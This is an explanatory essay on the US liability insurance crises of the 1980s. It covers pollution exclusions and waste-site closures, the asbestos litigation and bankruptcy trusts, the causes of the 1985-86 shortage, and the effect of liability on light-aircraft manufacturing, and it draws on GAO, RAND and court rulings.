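By late 1987 one insurance group, AIG, was still actively selling pollution cover. Others wrote the occasional policy to keep a good customer. According to GAO's *Issues Surrounding Insurance Availability* (1987), AIG's officials said the group had survived because it had assessed the risks and management of every site before insuring it, and that its competitors had been less careful. AIG refused to cover closed sites because nobody was actively managing them. Even so, it cut its maximum cover from $20 million to $10 million after 1984, when reinsurance became scarce.

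AIG estimated that it had approved about 2,000 applicants in the previous year and that only 400 of them bought a policy. Its officials guessed that the others found the premium too high or the cover too narrow. If the estimate is right, price caused part of the shortage, at least for sites that AIG considered well run.

The industry's attempts to insure itself went badly. A trade association of waste companies planned a jointly owned insurer but gave up because its few very large members and many small ones couldn't agree on fair contributions. Another group hoped to insure the largest American corporations, but the corporations wouldn't put up the starting capital, and the group's founder abandoned the plan in August 1987.

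### The sites that lost permission to operate

A factory that lost its pollution cover could carry on without insurance, but a waste site could lose its permission to operate. Congress had let existing waste sites run under "interim status" until EPA granted them permits. In 1984 Congress decided that land disposal sites would lose that status on November 8, 1985 unless their owners had applied for a permit and certified that the sites met the requirements on groundwater monitoring and financial responsibility (*Termination of interim status*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2000).

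Of the country's 1,538 land disposal sites, 543 certified in time, according to GAO's briefing *Hazardous Waste* (January 1987). The other 995, almost two-thirds, therefore had to stop taking waste and close.

Insurers may not have caused all 995 failures, because a site could fail for several reasons and GAO's count doesn't divide the sites by cause. The monitoring rules required at least one well uphill of the waste, where the groundwater was still clean, and at least three downhill. The financial responsibility rules required owners to have money set aside for closing the site properly and money to compensate the neighbours. Some owners may have decided that land disposal was no longer worth the trouble.

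GAO's 1988 survey is the best indirect evidence. About a third of the sites had left land disposal since 1982, and GAO asked their owners to rate possible reasons for leaving from 0 (not important) to 2 (very important).

| Reason for stopping | Small companies | Large companies |
|---|---|---|
| Could not find insurance | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Regulation under the 1976 act | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Insurer excluded the cover they wanted | 1.3 | 0.6 |
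| Could not meet groundwater monitoring rules | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Small companies, those with sales of $50 million or less, gave insurance and regulation about equal weight, while large companies mostly wanted to escape regulation. I expect the small companies' answers to overstate the role of insurance somewhat, because the questionnaire was about insurance and companies find it easier to blame an insurer than their own wells.

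The two groups also left the business at nearly the same rate. If lack of insurance had caused companies to leave, small ones should have left faster, because they were less likely to pass the financial test.

The timing also limits how many of the closures the new exclusion can explain. The 1986 standard form came into use about two months after the deadline, although some insurers had attached the exclusion earlier. In the specialist market, the number of gradual policies fell most steeply between the 1985 and 1986 policy years, from 54 to 17. According to GAO, large companies did not feel the shortage until 1986, while some small ones had already closed because of it. The shrinking specialist market probably contributed to some small sites closing in 1985, but most of the 995 must have had other problems as well or instead.

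The companies that stayed in business relied more on their own money. About two-thirds used insurance to satisfy the rule from 1982 to 1984, but only 42% did in 1986. Most of the others passed the financial test. This fits the prediction that risky work moves to firms with enough assets when a regulator still requires proof of ability to pay. EPA later accepted more kinds of proof, adding guarantees from parent companies in 1986 and letters of credit, surety bonds and trust funds in 1988.

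Losing permission to operate did not make a site safe. GAO reviewed 133 uncertified sites, mostly ones that EPA already considered suspicious, and found that 23 had kept operating after the deadline. Closing a site properly meant removing or capping the waste, which was slow. In the three EPA regions that GAO visited, only 2 of 458 closing sites had finished by September 1986, and EPA expected the work to continue into 1990. In *US EPA v. Environmental Waste Control, Inc* (1989), the federal district court for northern Indiana held that the Four County Landfill had operated illegally since the deadline and that hazardous waste had escaped from it into the groundwater and air. GAO's later report *Hazardous Waste* found that missing monitoring wells and long negotiations were still delaying closures, and that contamination might be spreading in the meantime.

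### Pollution cover with inspections

Specialist cover recovered slowly. GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1994) describes the market in 1991, based on a random sample of all kinds of hazardous waste site. It identified 24 insurers, but one AIG company provided nearly 77% of the cover. Among land disposal companies, 36% used insurance for sudden accidents, up from 32% in 1986. The median price of a policy covering both sudden and gradual pollution had risen from just under $20 to more than $25 per $1,000 of cover. At that price, the $8 million of annual cover that a land disposal site needed would cost over $200,000.

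Insurers now wanted to know more about the sites they covered. For 80% of insured sites, they had required an environmental assessment, usually by an engineering firm, before selling a policy. They required a site inspection in 55% of cases and checked management practices in half, for instance by requiring better safety and security measures. About 70% of the insured sites had policies that excluded contamination from before the policy began. The median deductible was $100,000 on $1 million of cover, so owners still paid for small spills.

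This resembles the insurance Ben-Shahar and Logue describe, in which the insurer acts as a private inspector. Together with the financial responsibility rule, it gave insurers some of the power of a licensing agency, since a company that couldn't pass the financial test or find a guarantor needed an insurer's approval to operate. GAO thought it likely that some sites that closed for lack of insurance had been badly run, but it couldn't tell how often insurers had turned a site down because it was dangerous. The most common reasons companies reported were that cover wasn't available or that the insurer was leaving the business. GAO also didn't measure whether the inspected sites leaked less than the others.

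Few businesses outside the waste trade could use this market. Julian and Schlumberger judged in 1996 that separate pollution policies were so expensive that they made sense only for industries with a high risk of clean-up claims. A small plating shop, for example, would usually have gone without one.

### How much credit does the exclusion deserve?

Regulation and Superfund probably explain most of the change in how companies handled waste. In its 1984 amendments, the U.S. Congress introduced rules on land disposal, minimum technology, groundwater monitoring and financial responsibility at once, so any improvement in the late 1980s could have come from one of these. Insurers' 1970 exclusion was meant to end coverage of slow leaks, but by 1984 so many sites were failing to monitor their groundwater that Congress set a deadline. Courts had made the exclusion's scope unclear, so this isn't a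 clean test of its effect, but it doesn't suggest that the exclusion had made companies careful.

The exclusion should still have added to Superfund's effect on how carefully firms handled new waste, though neither could change how they had buried waste in the past. Suppose a plating shop that can pay its debts has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 million clean-up. With $1 million of cover, its share of the cost averages $10,000 a year, and without cover it averages $20,000. If Superfund didn't exist and the shop faced only a 1% chance each year of a $100,000 claim from a neighbour, losing cover would cost it $1,000 a year on average. The exclusion mattered more because Superfund had made the bills larger.

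There is little sign that losing insurance made companies produce less waste. American sites were handling 275 million metric tons of hazardous waste a year by the time of GAO's 1994 report, and the volume was growing. Surveys in the mid-1980s found that the main obstacles to reducing waste were economic, such as the cost of modernising a plant. GAO concluded that insurance was a lesser obstacle.

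A lack of insurance could even hinder new clean-up technology. EPA was running trials of new treatment methods at Superfund sites, and GAO spoke to 11 of the 12 original participants. One had dropped out because it couldn't get pollution insurance. Of the others, three had liability insurance, three relied on EPA to cover their liability, one had decided to bear the risk itself, and three were undecided. A company with a new, safer way of destroying waste had no track record to show an insurer, so it could have more trouble getting cover than a company using an established method.

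The withdrawal had its clearest effect where the law required proof of ability to pay. About 4,000 waste sites had to meet this requirement, and some of the small ones closed because they lost cover. More than 100,000 other companies produced or handled hazardous substances. Few of them had pollution insurance in 1987, and they could keep operating without it. Congress had told EPA in 1980 to write financial responsibility rules for the riskier ones, but by 1987 EPA still had no timetable for doing so.

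## Did insurers' retreat from asbestos change the asbestos industry?

Insurers' retreat changed the asbestos industry little, mainly because it came so late. Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that doesn't burn, and American companies put it into pipe insulation, floor tiles, roofing, cement pipes and brakes. Liability insurers excluded it on a large scale only in the mid-1980s, at about the same time as they excluded pollution. According to the US Geological Survey report *Worldwide Asbestos Supply and Consumption Trends from 1900 through 2003* (Virta 2006), the country used 31.5 million metric tons of asbestos over that period. More than 97% of that asbestos went into products before 1985.

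### An early warning from life insurers

Life insurers had become wary of asbestos much earlier. *Mortality from Respiratory Diseases in Dusty Trades* (Hoffman, 1918), a US Bureau of Labor Statistics bulletin, reported that American and Canadian life insurers generally declined asbestos workers because they assumed the work was unhealthy.

There was little evidence behind this. The life insurer Prudential had recorded only 13 deaths among asbestos workers from 1907 to 1914, three of them from tuberculosis. Hoffman believed that the dust made workers prone to tuberculosis, a disease that also killed many people who had never worked with asbestos. He called for a proper medical investigation.

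The refusals also put the cost on the wrong people. A worker whom the life insurers turned down lost a death benefit for his family, while the manufacturer's insurance bill stayed the same. The manufacturer would have paid more only if workers had demanded higher wages for the danger, and most knew too little about it to do so.

A British factory inspector had more influence than life insurers, who could only turn asbestos workers away. Hoffman describes a factory with fewer than 40 workers where five people with lung disease had died in five years. The inspector traced the worst dust to a process in which a man beat asbestos mattresses flat with a wooden flail while women sewed beside him. He called for exhaust ventilation there, and a doctor began examining the workers every year.

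American companies used about 125,000 tons of asbestos in 1918 and 803,000 tons in 1973. Life insurers still paid attention to the health of asbestos workers, which was the subject of a presentation at the April 1957 meeting of the Home Office Life Underwriters Association (1957). But liability insurers kept selling manufacturers general policies with no asbestos exclusion. This was silent cover, meaning the policies covered asbestos claims without naming them, and for years few people sued.

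### Forty years between the dust and the claim

Researchers linked asbestos to asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, between the 1920s and the 1940s. By the early 1960s they had proved that it also caused lung cancer. Many manufacturers still failed to warn workers or protect them adequately, according to *Asbestos Litigation* (2005), a report by the research organisation RAND. Asbestos is the only known cause of mesothelioma, a deadly cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Symptoms typically appear about 40 years after exposure.

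A delay this long weakens the incentive to be careful, even for a company with no insurance. Suppose a manufacturer expects to pay $1 million in 40 years to a worker it exposes to asbestos today. If its money earns 5% a year, it can cover the claim by setting aside about $142,000 now. Its managers will have retired by the time the worker sues, so they may ignore the claim.

In 1950 a manufacturer also had reason to doubt it would ever have to pay damages. Workers' compensation laws generally stopped employees from suing their own employers, and courts had not yet held manufacturers liable to the tradesmen who installed their products. The courts' position changed in 1973, when a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for Clarence Borel, an insulation worker who had sued the manufacturers for failing to warn him of the danger. Thousands of similar suits followed.

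### Which year's insurer has to pay?

Keene, one of the defendants, made insulation containing asbestos from 1948 to 1972. By 1981 it faced more than 6,000 lawsuits. It had bought general liability insurance from four companies in turn, and each of them either refused to pay or agreed to cover only part of the cost.

These were occurrence policies, so coverage depended on when the injury happened, which is hard to date for asbestos disease. An insulator might breathe dust while one insurer provided coverage, develop scarring under a second and be diagnosed under a third. Three of Keene's insurers argued that injury occurred only when the disease became apparent. The fourth, Hartford, argued that it occurred when the worker breathed the fibres, and that insurers should divide the cost according to the years of exposure each had covered. The trial court agreed with Hartford and told Keene to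 pay for any years of exposure when it had been uninsured.

In *Keene Corporation v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981), the federal appeals court in Washington reversed the lower court's ruling. It reasoned that a company buys liability insurance to swap an uncertain loss for a fixed premium. Keene could therefore reasonably expect its policies to cover all its future liability, except for injuries it could have known about when it bought them. Basing coverage only on exposure would leave a company uninsured for diseases already developing, unseen, when it bought its first policy, while basing it only on diagnosis would let insurers drop a manufacturer before the diagnoses arrived.

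The court held that breathing the fibres, the later lung damage and the appearance of the disease each triggered coverage, so every insurer whose policy was in force between first exposure and illness was liable. The Environmental Law Reporter (1982) noted that each could be liable for the full amount, leaving the insurers to divide the cost among themselves.

Suppose an insulation worker breathed dust from Keene's products from 1963 to 1970. The table shows who would pay if he fell ill in 1979 or in 1995, assuming every policy after 1985 excluded asbestos. It leaves out one overlapping policy that the parties disputed.

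| What counts as the injury | Ill in 1979 | Ill in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing the dust | Insurance Company of North America and Aetna, in shares | The same two insurers |
| Appearance of the disease | Liberty Mutual | Nobody |
| Any stage, as in *Keene* | All four insurers | All Keene's insurers from 1963 to 1985 |

Under *Keene*, excluding asbestos from new policies in 1985 removed only the extra limits those policies would have added. If courts had looked only at when the disease appeared, insurers could have escaped most of the remaining claims through the exclusion. Coverage Opinions' *Happy 40th B-day To Keene*, an article for insurance lawyers, credits the ruling with making long-expired policies available for claims.

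Other courts chose different rules. In 1980 another federal appeals court had chosen the exposure rule, and the trial court in a case that reached the First Circuit (1982) chose a rule based on when the disease appeared. A manufacturer's cover for old exposure could therefore depend on where it sued, which was one reason policyholders and insurers fought for so long.

### What the old policies paid

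RAND estimated from confidential company data and interviews that by the end of 2002 about 730,000 people had claimed compensation, and defendants and insurers had spent roughly $70 billion. They spent all but about $1.7 billion of that after 1985. Annual spending rose from about $0.5 billion in 1985 to about $9 billion in 2002, while the country's use of asbestos fell by 96%. The new exclusions did little to limit this spending because most of it was for exposure in earlier decades.

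Of the $54 billion spent on asbestos claims by the end of 2000, American insurers paid about $22 billion and foreign insurers $8 billion to $12 billion. London insurers paid more than half of the foreign share, which implies over $4 billion. Lloyd's of London, a market in which wealthy individuals backed policies with everything they owned, nearly collapsed in the early 1990s, partly because of American asbestos claims. Lloyd's passed old liabilities on from year to year, so some losses ruined investors who joined decades after the market sold the policies. In 1996 it moved its old liabilities into a separate company, Equitas.

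Less than half of the money spent on asbestos litigation reached the people who were ill or had been exposed. RAND estimated that claimants kept about $30 billion after paying their legal costs. Defendants and insurers spent another $21 billion on their own legal costs, including suits against each other.

### Manville and the trusts

Johns-Manville, the largest producer of asbestos products, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982, before the wholesale exclusions. It could still pay its current debts, but the bankruptcy judge noted that it had filed because it expected an enormous number of future claims.

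The court let the company stay in business by moving its asbestos liabilities to a trust, which became the only place where victims could claim against the company. The trust received assets worth more than $3 billion, including 80% of the company's stock and $695 million from its insurers. The plan allowed for 50,000 to 100,000 claims beyond those already filed and promised to pay the agreed value of every claim in full. The trust began paying in 1988 and within two years was in danger of running out of money. In 1990 a judge stopped all but the most urgent payments. Payments resumed in 1995 at 10% of a claim's value and fell to 5% in 2001, when consultants expected at least 1.5 million more claims.

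Other asbestos companies followed Manville into bankruptcy. RAND counted 73 by the summer of 2004, while the economist Michelle White counted 85. RAND treated a parent company and its subsidiaries as one case, which may explain some of the difference.

As the main manufacturers dropped out, lawyers pursued companies with weaker links to asbestos. Plaintiffs had sued at least 8,400 organisations by 2002. Companies outside the traditional asbestos industries paid about a quarter of the costs in the early 1980s and about 60% by the late 1990s. RAND warns that this shift undermines deterrence, because executives who think lawsuits have little to do with their own conduct have no reason to change it.

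At least one manufacturer tried to put its assets out of claimants' reach, as the theory predicts for firms facing claims they can't pay. In June 1986 Raymark, already in severe financial trouble, created a subsidiary called Raytech. After a series of transactions, Raytech owned Raymark's only two profitable divisions and, on paper, none of its asbestos liability. One court held in 1988 that Raytech had inherited the liability, and another confirmed in 1998 that the liability was unlimited. Raymark was trying to escape claims over old exposure, so although the timing fits the insurance crisis, it would have had much the same motive if its insurers had never excluded asbestos.

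### The contractors who removed asbestos

The exclusions affected companies that removed asbestos from buildings more than they affected manufacturers. Stripping an old ceiling releases dust, so the contractor creates new exposure. The manufacturer's old occurrence policies don't protect the contractor, and the contractor's own new policy excludes asbestos. A small firm that worked on a school in 1987 could face claims from former pupils in 2027 with no insurance to cover them.

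The need for this work was growing just as insurance for it disappeared. The Asbestos Hazard Emergency Response Act of 1986 required American schools to inspect their buildings for asbestos and plan how to deal with it. The act also directed EPA to study whether schools and contractors could get liability insurance, and how a lack of it affected their work.

A school that insisted on proof of insurance would probably have fewer bidders and pay more. Without that requirement, a school might hire a contractor with too few assets to pay damages, who would have little reason to buy the plastic sheeting and air filters that stop fibres from spreading. The exclusion could make asbestos removal scarcer or more dangerous, much as a lack of pollution cover discouraged a company with a new clean-up technology.

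Some of the removals that didn't happen may have been unnecessary. EPA advised that asbestos in good condition is often safer left alone, because removing it badly can put more fibres into the air. A shortage of insured contractors did the most harm where the asbestos was already crumbling.

### Why companies stopped using asbestos

American use of asbestos had fallen by 72% from its peak by 1984. These are Virta's figures:

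| Year | Use (thousand metric tons) |
|---|---|
| 1973 | 803 |
| 1975 | 552 |
| 1976 | 659 |
| 1979 | 564 |
| 1980 | 356 |
| 1982 | 247 |
| 1984 | 226 |
| 1985 | 162 |
| 1987 | 84 |
| 1990 | 41 |
| 2000 | 15 |

Part of the early drop in asbestos use came from supply problems, not health concerns. Canada supplied most of the country's asbestos, and in 1975 a mill fire, a landslide and strikes cut Canadian output by 36%. Use recovered somewhat in 1976. The sharpest sustained fall came from 1979 to 1982, when use dropped by more than half. Construction was in a slump for much of that time, but use did not recover when the economy did.

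The exclusions might have contributed to the later decline in asbestos use. Use barely fell between 1982 and 1984, then fell by about 25% a year until 1990. But it had fallen at roughly the same rate from 1979 to 1982, before the wholesale exclusions. The industry also faced other pressures in the late 1980s, including a ban that EPA proposed in 1986, so we can't isolate the effect of insurance from the yearly totals.

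The availability of substitutes influenced how quickly manufacturers cut their use of asbestos. Makers of cement pipe, whose buyers could switch to plastic or ductile iron, used 79% less asbestos in 1980 than in 1974, while makers of brakes and other friction products used only 29% less. But substitutes can't explain the whole American decline, because buyers in other countries could also get them, and China and Russia together still used more than 900,000 tons of asbestos in 2003.

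Regulation clearly mattered, especially limits on workers' exposure, but the United States gave up almost all use of asbestos without an effective general ban. The EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989, and a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991. Use still fell by more than half over the next nine years. By 2025 it was about 50 tons, all in the chlorine industry, according to *Asbestos*, the Geological Survey's yearly summary (Flanagan, 2026). The government did not ban imports of the fibre until May 2024.

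The most likely main causes are therefore the lawsuits and the medical evidence that made them possible. Virta and Flanagan both say that health and liability concerns pushed manufacturers towards substitutes. The effects of these two concerns are hard to separate, because proof that asbestos kills people frightened customers and helped plaintiffs in court.

Insurance may even have slowed the change. Keene's policies had essentially the same wording from 1961 to 1980, so its insurers kept covering asbestos injuries for seven years after the Borel ruling. A manufacturer with similar cover that kept selling asbestos in 1975 could expect its insurers to pay much of the cost of the injuries. American companies used nearly 6 million tons of asbestos from 1973 to 1984. If insurers had excluded asbestos in 1973, manufacturers would have had a stronger reason to stop sooner. But anyone they still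 exposed would have had to rely on the manufacturers' own assets for compensation, and many of those manufacturers went bankrupt.

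## What did businesses do when liability cover disappeared in 1985 and 1986?

Most businesses paid more for less cover. Insurers excluded pollution and asbestos most completely, but cities, day-care centres, midwives and company directors also struggled to find liability insurance. A minority went uninsured, set up their own insurers or gave up the activity they couldn't insure. Between 1985 and 1987, 46 of the 50 states changed their laws on injury claims.

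### How severe was the shortage?

American general liability premiums rose from $6.5 billion in 1984 to $11.5 billion in 1985 and $19.4 billion in 1986, according to Viscusi and Born's *The National Implications of Liability Reforms* (1994). The price per dollar of cover probably rose even faster, because many customers were buying less cover. Priest's *Puzzles of the Tort Crisis* (1987) collects examples from the press. Mississauga, Ontario, paid twice as much for $7 million of cover as it had paid for $15 million, so each dollar of cover cost it more than four times as much. Insurers cut cover for Hartford, Connecticut, from $31 million to $4 million, and raised Baton Rouge's deductible from $100,000 to $500,000.

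A survey that GAO published in 1988 gives a calmer picture. GAO wrote to 250 large organisations and 200 small businesses, and about half of the large ones and 30% of the small ones replied. These are the large organisations' answers:

| Type of cover | Median premium rise, 1985 to 1986 | Needed cover but couldn't find it, 1985 | Needed cover but couldn't find it, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability, first layer | 54% | 0% | 0% |
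| General liability, higher layers | 214% | 3% | 3% |
| Directors' and officers' liability, first layer | 43% | 4% | 5% |
| Directors' and officers' liability, higher layers | Not reported | 16% | 22% |
| Pollution, first layer | Not reported | 32% | 55% |

Liability insurance still cost these organisations only 0.6% of their receipts in 1986, up from 0.3%. The small businesses' general liability costs rose by a median of 14%, and none said it couldn't find cover.

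The survey probably missed the worst cases, because GAO drew its sample from the lists of two business associations, and a day-care centre that had already closed would not have been on them. GAO warned that it couldn't detect small pockets of trouble. Abraham reports that in some states in 1986, day-care centres, nurse-midwives, bars and some obstetricians could not buy liability insurance at any price for months at a time.

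### Why did it happen so suddenly?

Insurers had spent six years undercutting each other in what Time's *Insurance Shock* called a rate war. While interest rates were high, they earned enough by investing the premiums to make up for underpricing the policies. In 1984 their losses on the policies grew by $8 billion, but their investment income grew by only $1.7 billion. The industry lost $3.8 billion before tax, according to a paper in the files of the Alaska Legislature.

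Premiums had to rise after that, but not threefold. Abraham estimated that lower interest rates could justify a rise of at most about 50%, even for insurance where the average claim takes six to eight years to pay. Interest rates had also fallen sharply in 1982 and 1983, while premiums stayed low.

Insurers and the Reagan administration blamed lawsuits for the loss of cover. Viscusi (1991), in *The Dimensions of the Product Liability Crisis*, agreed that claims really had been growing for decades. In his account, this growth first caused a shortage of cover in the early 1980s, and high interest rates hid much of the cost until 1985. Viscusi and Born counted 7,677 federal personal injury suits over products in 1984 and 12,507 in 1985.

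But asbestos accounted for much of that jump, which came after insurers had begun to pull back in late 1984. Kotula (1987), in *A Tale of Two Theories*, pointed out that 98% of civil cases were in state courts, where new cases grew roughly in line with the population from 1978 to 1984.

Priest had a subtler version of the lawsuit explanation. When courts make a ladder manufacturer pay for falls, the price of every ladder includes insurance for whoever buys it. The manufacturer can't charge careless buyers more, so careful buyers pay part of the cost of careless buyers' falls, and some stop buying ladders. Low-risk manufacturers likewise leave the insurance pool and insure themselves. Insurers then raise deductibles, cut limits and add exclusions to keep the remaining low-risk customers, and if that fails they stop selling the cover.

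This explains why insurers would refuse to sell at all, and why they did so while injury rates were falling. It could also explain a sudden collapse, since each policyholder that leaves makes the next more likely to leave. The evidence that policyholders left ordinary insurers is weaker. In GAO's survey, 14 of 121 large organisations got their first layer of general liability cover from somewhere other than an ordinary insurer in 1985, and 13 of 119 did so in 1986.

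The economist Ralph Winter emphasised insurers' capital, which they need to survive a bad year. The amount of insurance they can sell is a multiple of that capital. Suppose an insurer with $100 million of capital sells $200 million of policies a year. If it loses $20 million, it has to cut its sales to $160 million until it has rebuilt its capital, and in the meantime customers compete for what is left. The theory assumes that insurers rebuild their capital from profits rather than by issuing new shares. It explains a sudden shortage better than slow growth in lawsuits does, but it requires a shock in late 1984, and its supporters disagree about what that shock was.

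Logue (1996), in *Toward a Tax-Based Explanation of the Liability Insurance Crisis*, proposed that insurers were responding to a coming change in tax law. Insurers could deduct the full amount they set aside for future claims years before paying those claims. An insurer that set aside $100 too much in 1985 saved $46 in tax at the 46% rate then in force. When it corrected the mistake a few years later, it owed tax on the $100 at the new rate, which Congress eventually set at 34%, so it kept $12.

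The tax debate coincided almost exactly with the crisis. Larger reserves also reduce the capital an insurer reports to its regulators, and so the amount of insurance it can sell. But an insurer that expected more claims would have raised its reserves too, so a rise in reserves alone doesn't show the motive.

The most plausible account combines several of these causes. The price war and rising claims had used up insurers' capital by 1984, and European reinsurers then cut back. Uncertainty about what courts would do next probably determined which customers insurers dropped first. Tax planning may have made the shortage of capital look worse than it was.

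### The states' case against the insurers

Some critics thought the crisis was a conspiracy. In January 1985 the president of ISO, which then suggested prices as well as policy wording, told an industry conference that the need for large premium increases was "absolute". Insurers' return on their capital rose from 1.8% in 1984 to 11.6% in 1986.

That return was still below the 15.5% average for American industry in 1986. Insurance also had many sellers, none with a large market share, and new ones could enter cheaply. Abraham adds that a cartel would hardly refuse to sell to customers willing to pay very high prices.

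The nineteen states that sued the industry had a better argument, because their case was mainly about policy terms. *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993) sets out their allegations. The U.S. Supreme Court assumed these were true, but only to decide whether the case could go ahead.

By the end of 1983, ISO's board had approved two new general liability policies, one occurrence-based and one claims-made. Both still covered sudden pollution, such as a leak from a burst tank. The insurer Hartford wanted to abolish the occurrence version, exclude all pollution and count legal fees towards the policy's limit. It also wanted claims-made policies to exclude incidents before a set date. ISO's committees voted against these changes.

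The states said that in March 1984 Hartford persuaded General Re, the largest American reinsurer, to help. The reinsurers' trade association told ISO that its members would not reinsure policies written on the new forms. Hartford and three other large insurers, Aetna, Allstate and CIGNA, encouraged reinsurers in London to take the same position.

ISO then invited reinsurers to address its executive committee for the first time. The committee voted to exclude all pollution from both policies and add the cut-off date to the claims-made policy, but it kept the occurrence policy and left legal fees outside the limit. Once most states had approved the new forms, ISO stopped providing the data insurers needed to price the old form, and most of its members could not afford to keep using it.

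A 1945 law, the McCarran-Ferguson Act, exempts insurance from federal antitrust law where states regulate it, unless insurers organise a boycott. The Court defined boycotts narrowly, by five votes to four. Reinsurers are boycotting an insurer if they refuse to reinsure its unrelated business to make it drop pollution cover. Reinsurers that jointly refuse to reinsure pollution policies until the terms change are acting as a cartel, but this is not a boycott because they are only bargaining over those policies.

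The Court held that most of the claims, read in the states' favour, described boycotts and could go ahead. It also let American courts hear the claims against the London reinsurers. It sent the cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether the insurers had done what the states alleged.

If true, the allegations help explain why the 1986 pollution exclusion appeared in so many policies at once. They also weaken the claim that nobody could insure sudden pollution, since most of the insurers on ISO's committees had been willing to do so in 1983. They do less to explain why premiums tripled.

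### Going without insurance, or closing

The most common response was to pay more for the same cover or less. Between 39% and 72% of the buyers in GAO's survey did so in 1986, depending on the type of cover. Most large companies could absorb the increase. Kotula cites a survey by the Conference Board, a business research group, in which two-thirds of the companies put the effect of insurance and lawsuits on their prices at 1% or less.

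Kotula also reports that many businesses were going bare, or operating without liability insurance. In GAO's survey this was rare except for pollution. Some cities and companies insured themselves, saving the premium and paying any claims themselves. Priest warned that this only delayed the cost. New York City had no liability insurer, and its payments for injury claims rose fivefold between 1978 and 1985.

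Others stopped doing things that might get them sued. Cities closed swimming pools and took equipment out of playgrounds, and New York City's schools removed their diving boards. The Cyclone roller coaster at Coney Island closed for a time. Almost all vaccine makers left the business. A quarter of the large corporations the Conference Board surveyed had withdrawn products or services because of liability, according to Priest.

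Insurance wasn't the only reason for these closures, since a city that pays its own claims also has a reason to remove a diving board. Closing a pool prevents every drowning there, but it also ends all the safe swimming, and many of the pools may have been worth their risk.

### Setting up new insurers

Some businesses formed captive insurers, often offshore, and some professions formed mutuals. By 1987, 40% of hospital doctors belonged to small mutual insurance groups, according to a figure Priest quotes. Large American corporations backed two new insurers in Bermuda, ACE in 1985 and XL in 1986. Both sold cover for very large claims, the part of the market where prices had risen most.

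ACE and XL probably had an easier task than the groups that failed to set up pollution insurers, because a general pool of large companies is less exposed to a single cause of loss than a pool of waste sites.

Congress made it easier for smaller businesses to do the same. A 1981 law had let manufacturers insure each other through "risk retention groups", or join together to buy cover from an ordinary insurer, despite state laws that would have prevented this. The Risk Retention Act amendments of 1986 extended the law from product liability to every kind of liability insurance. Members of a risk retention group still had to provide the capital themselves.

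States also ran programmes to match customers with willing insurers. In Illinois, 43% of applicants received an offer, but over a third of the offers took three to eleven months to arrive. A day-care centre that needed insurance to operate could have closed while it waited.

### Changing the law on injuries

Between 1985 and 1987, every state except Arkansas, Kentucky, North Carolina and Pennsylvania passed laws to limit general liability. Some capped damages for pain and suffering or restricted punitive damages. Others limited joint and several liability.

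Insurers campaigned for these laws, although less liability should eventually mean less demand for insurance. Abraham suggests that they wanted claims to be more predictable and feared that very high premiums would drive customers to insure themselves. The new laws could also cut insurers' costs on policies they had already sold.

Viscusi and Born tested the laws' effect with the loss ratio, which is insurers' losses on claims divided by their premiums. For general liability insurance, the ratio rose from 1.08 in 1984 to 1.17 in 1985, then dropped to 0.79 in 1986. It also fell in the four states that changed nothing, from 1.12 in 1985 to 0.74 in 1986. Viscusi and Born concluded that the laws mainly sped up a recovery that was already happening. The worst-performing insurers improved most in the states that acted first, but those states had started with the worst losses, so they had more room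 to recover.

Multiplying the ratios by the premiums gives losses of roughly $13.5 billion in 1985 and $15.3 billion in 1986. The cost of claims was still rising, so insurers' results improved because customers paid more.

### Why Cessna stopped making small aircraft

Makers of light aircraft are the usual example of an industry that liability nearly closed down. American manufacturers delivered almost 18,000 private, training and business aircraft in 1979, about 2,500 in 1985 and 1,300 in 1993, according to AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024). Cessna dropped several models from its 1986 range, including the small 152. Australian Aviation's *Is Liability Insurance Ruining US GA* (1986) predicted that Cessna's new owner, General Dynamics, might stop building light single-engine aircraft. Cessna closed those production lines the same year. Its rival Piper was in bankruptcy by 1991.

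A small aircraft can fly for 40 years, and its maker could be sued over a crash at any time in its life. Each year manufacturers paid for accidents to every aircraft they had ever built, and they had to recover the money from the few new ones they sold. By 1986 claims and legal defence cost the industry $210 million a year, according to a trade association estimate in FlightGlobal's *Congressional watchdog says legislation has helped GA manufacturing to recover*. That is $84,000 for each of the 2,500 aircraft shipped in 1985, close to the $80,000 per aircraft that the manufacturer Beech said it allowed for insurance. Spread over 1979's sales, the same bill would have been less than $12,000 an aircraft. Falling sales raised the cost per aircraft, and higher prices then reduced sales further.

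Lawsuits were probably not the only reason Cessna closed the lines, although one of its executives called unlimited exposure to them the "sole reason". Deliveries had already fallen by 86% between 1979 and 1985, and for most of that time insurers were cutting their prices. Aircraft buyers who needed loans faced very high interest rates, with banks charging even their best customers almost 19% in 1981. Buyers could also choose used aircraft.

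Production of new piston-engine aircraft fell from between 10,000 and 15,000 a year in the late 1970s to barely 500, according to the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994). Liability for aircraft already sold doesn't explain this drop on its own. A manufacturer keeps that liability even if it closes the production line, so in deciding whether to build another aircraft, it should count only the liability the new one adds. If old aircraft were the whole problem, a newcomer with none could have undercut Cessna, but no company made up the lost production. Either each new aircraft brought a large liability of its own, or demand was weak.

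In August 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which limits lawsuits over aircraft more than 18 years old. The act relieved manufacturers of much of the liability cost of their old aircraft and made new ones cheaper to sell. If a new aircraft would otherwise bring the same expected liability in each of 40 years, and the manufacturer's money earns 5% a year, ending the liability after 18 years cuts its present cost by about a third.

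Cessna had already promised to restart production of small airplanes if the law changed. It planned to spend at least $30 million and build 2,000 single-engine piston airplanes a year by 1998, according to AirTAP's *Cessna Says It Will Make More Small Airplanes*. It missed that target, but Warwick, an aviation journalist, reported that American manufacturers' shipments of piston aircraft rose from just under 500 in 1994 to more than 1,500 a few years later.

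GAO judged in 2001 that the act was the main contributor to the recovery in aircraft manufacturing, though it also credited the strong economy and the popularity of shared aircraft ownership. Output still recovered to only 10% to 15% of its late-1970s level. Manufacturers remained liable for an aircraft's first 18 years, which may have limited the recovery, but lawsuits seem unlikely to have caused most of the original fall.

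### What lasted after the market reopened

The shortage eased quickly. In January 1987, Gattuso remarked in *The Liability Insurance Crisis* that the subject had suddenly vanished from the news, half a year after filling the front pages. Day-care centres and nurse-midwives were finding cover again. Premiums took longer to fall, but Logue notes that by the mid-1990s buyers had enjoyed a long period of low prices.

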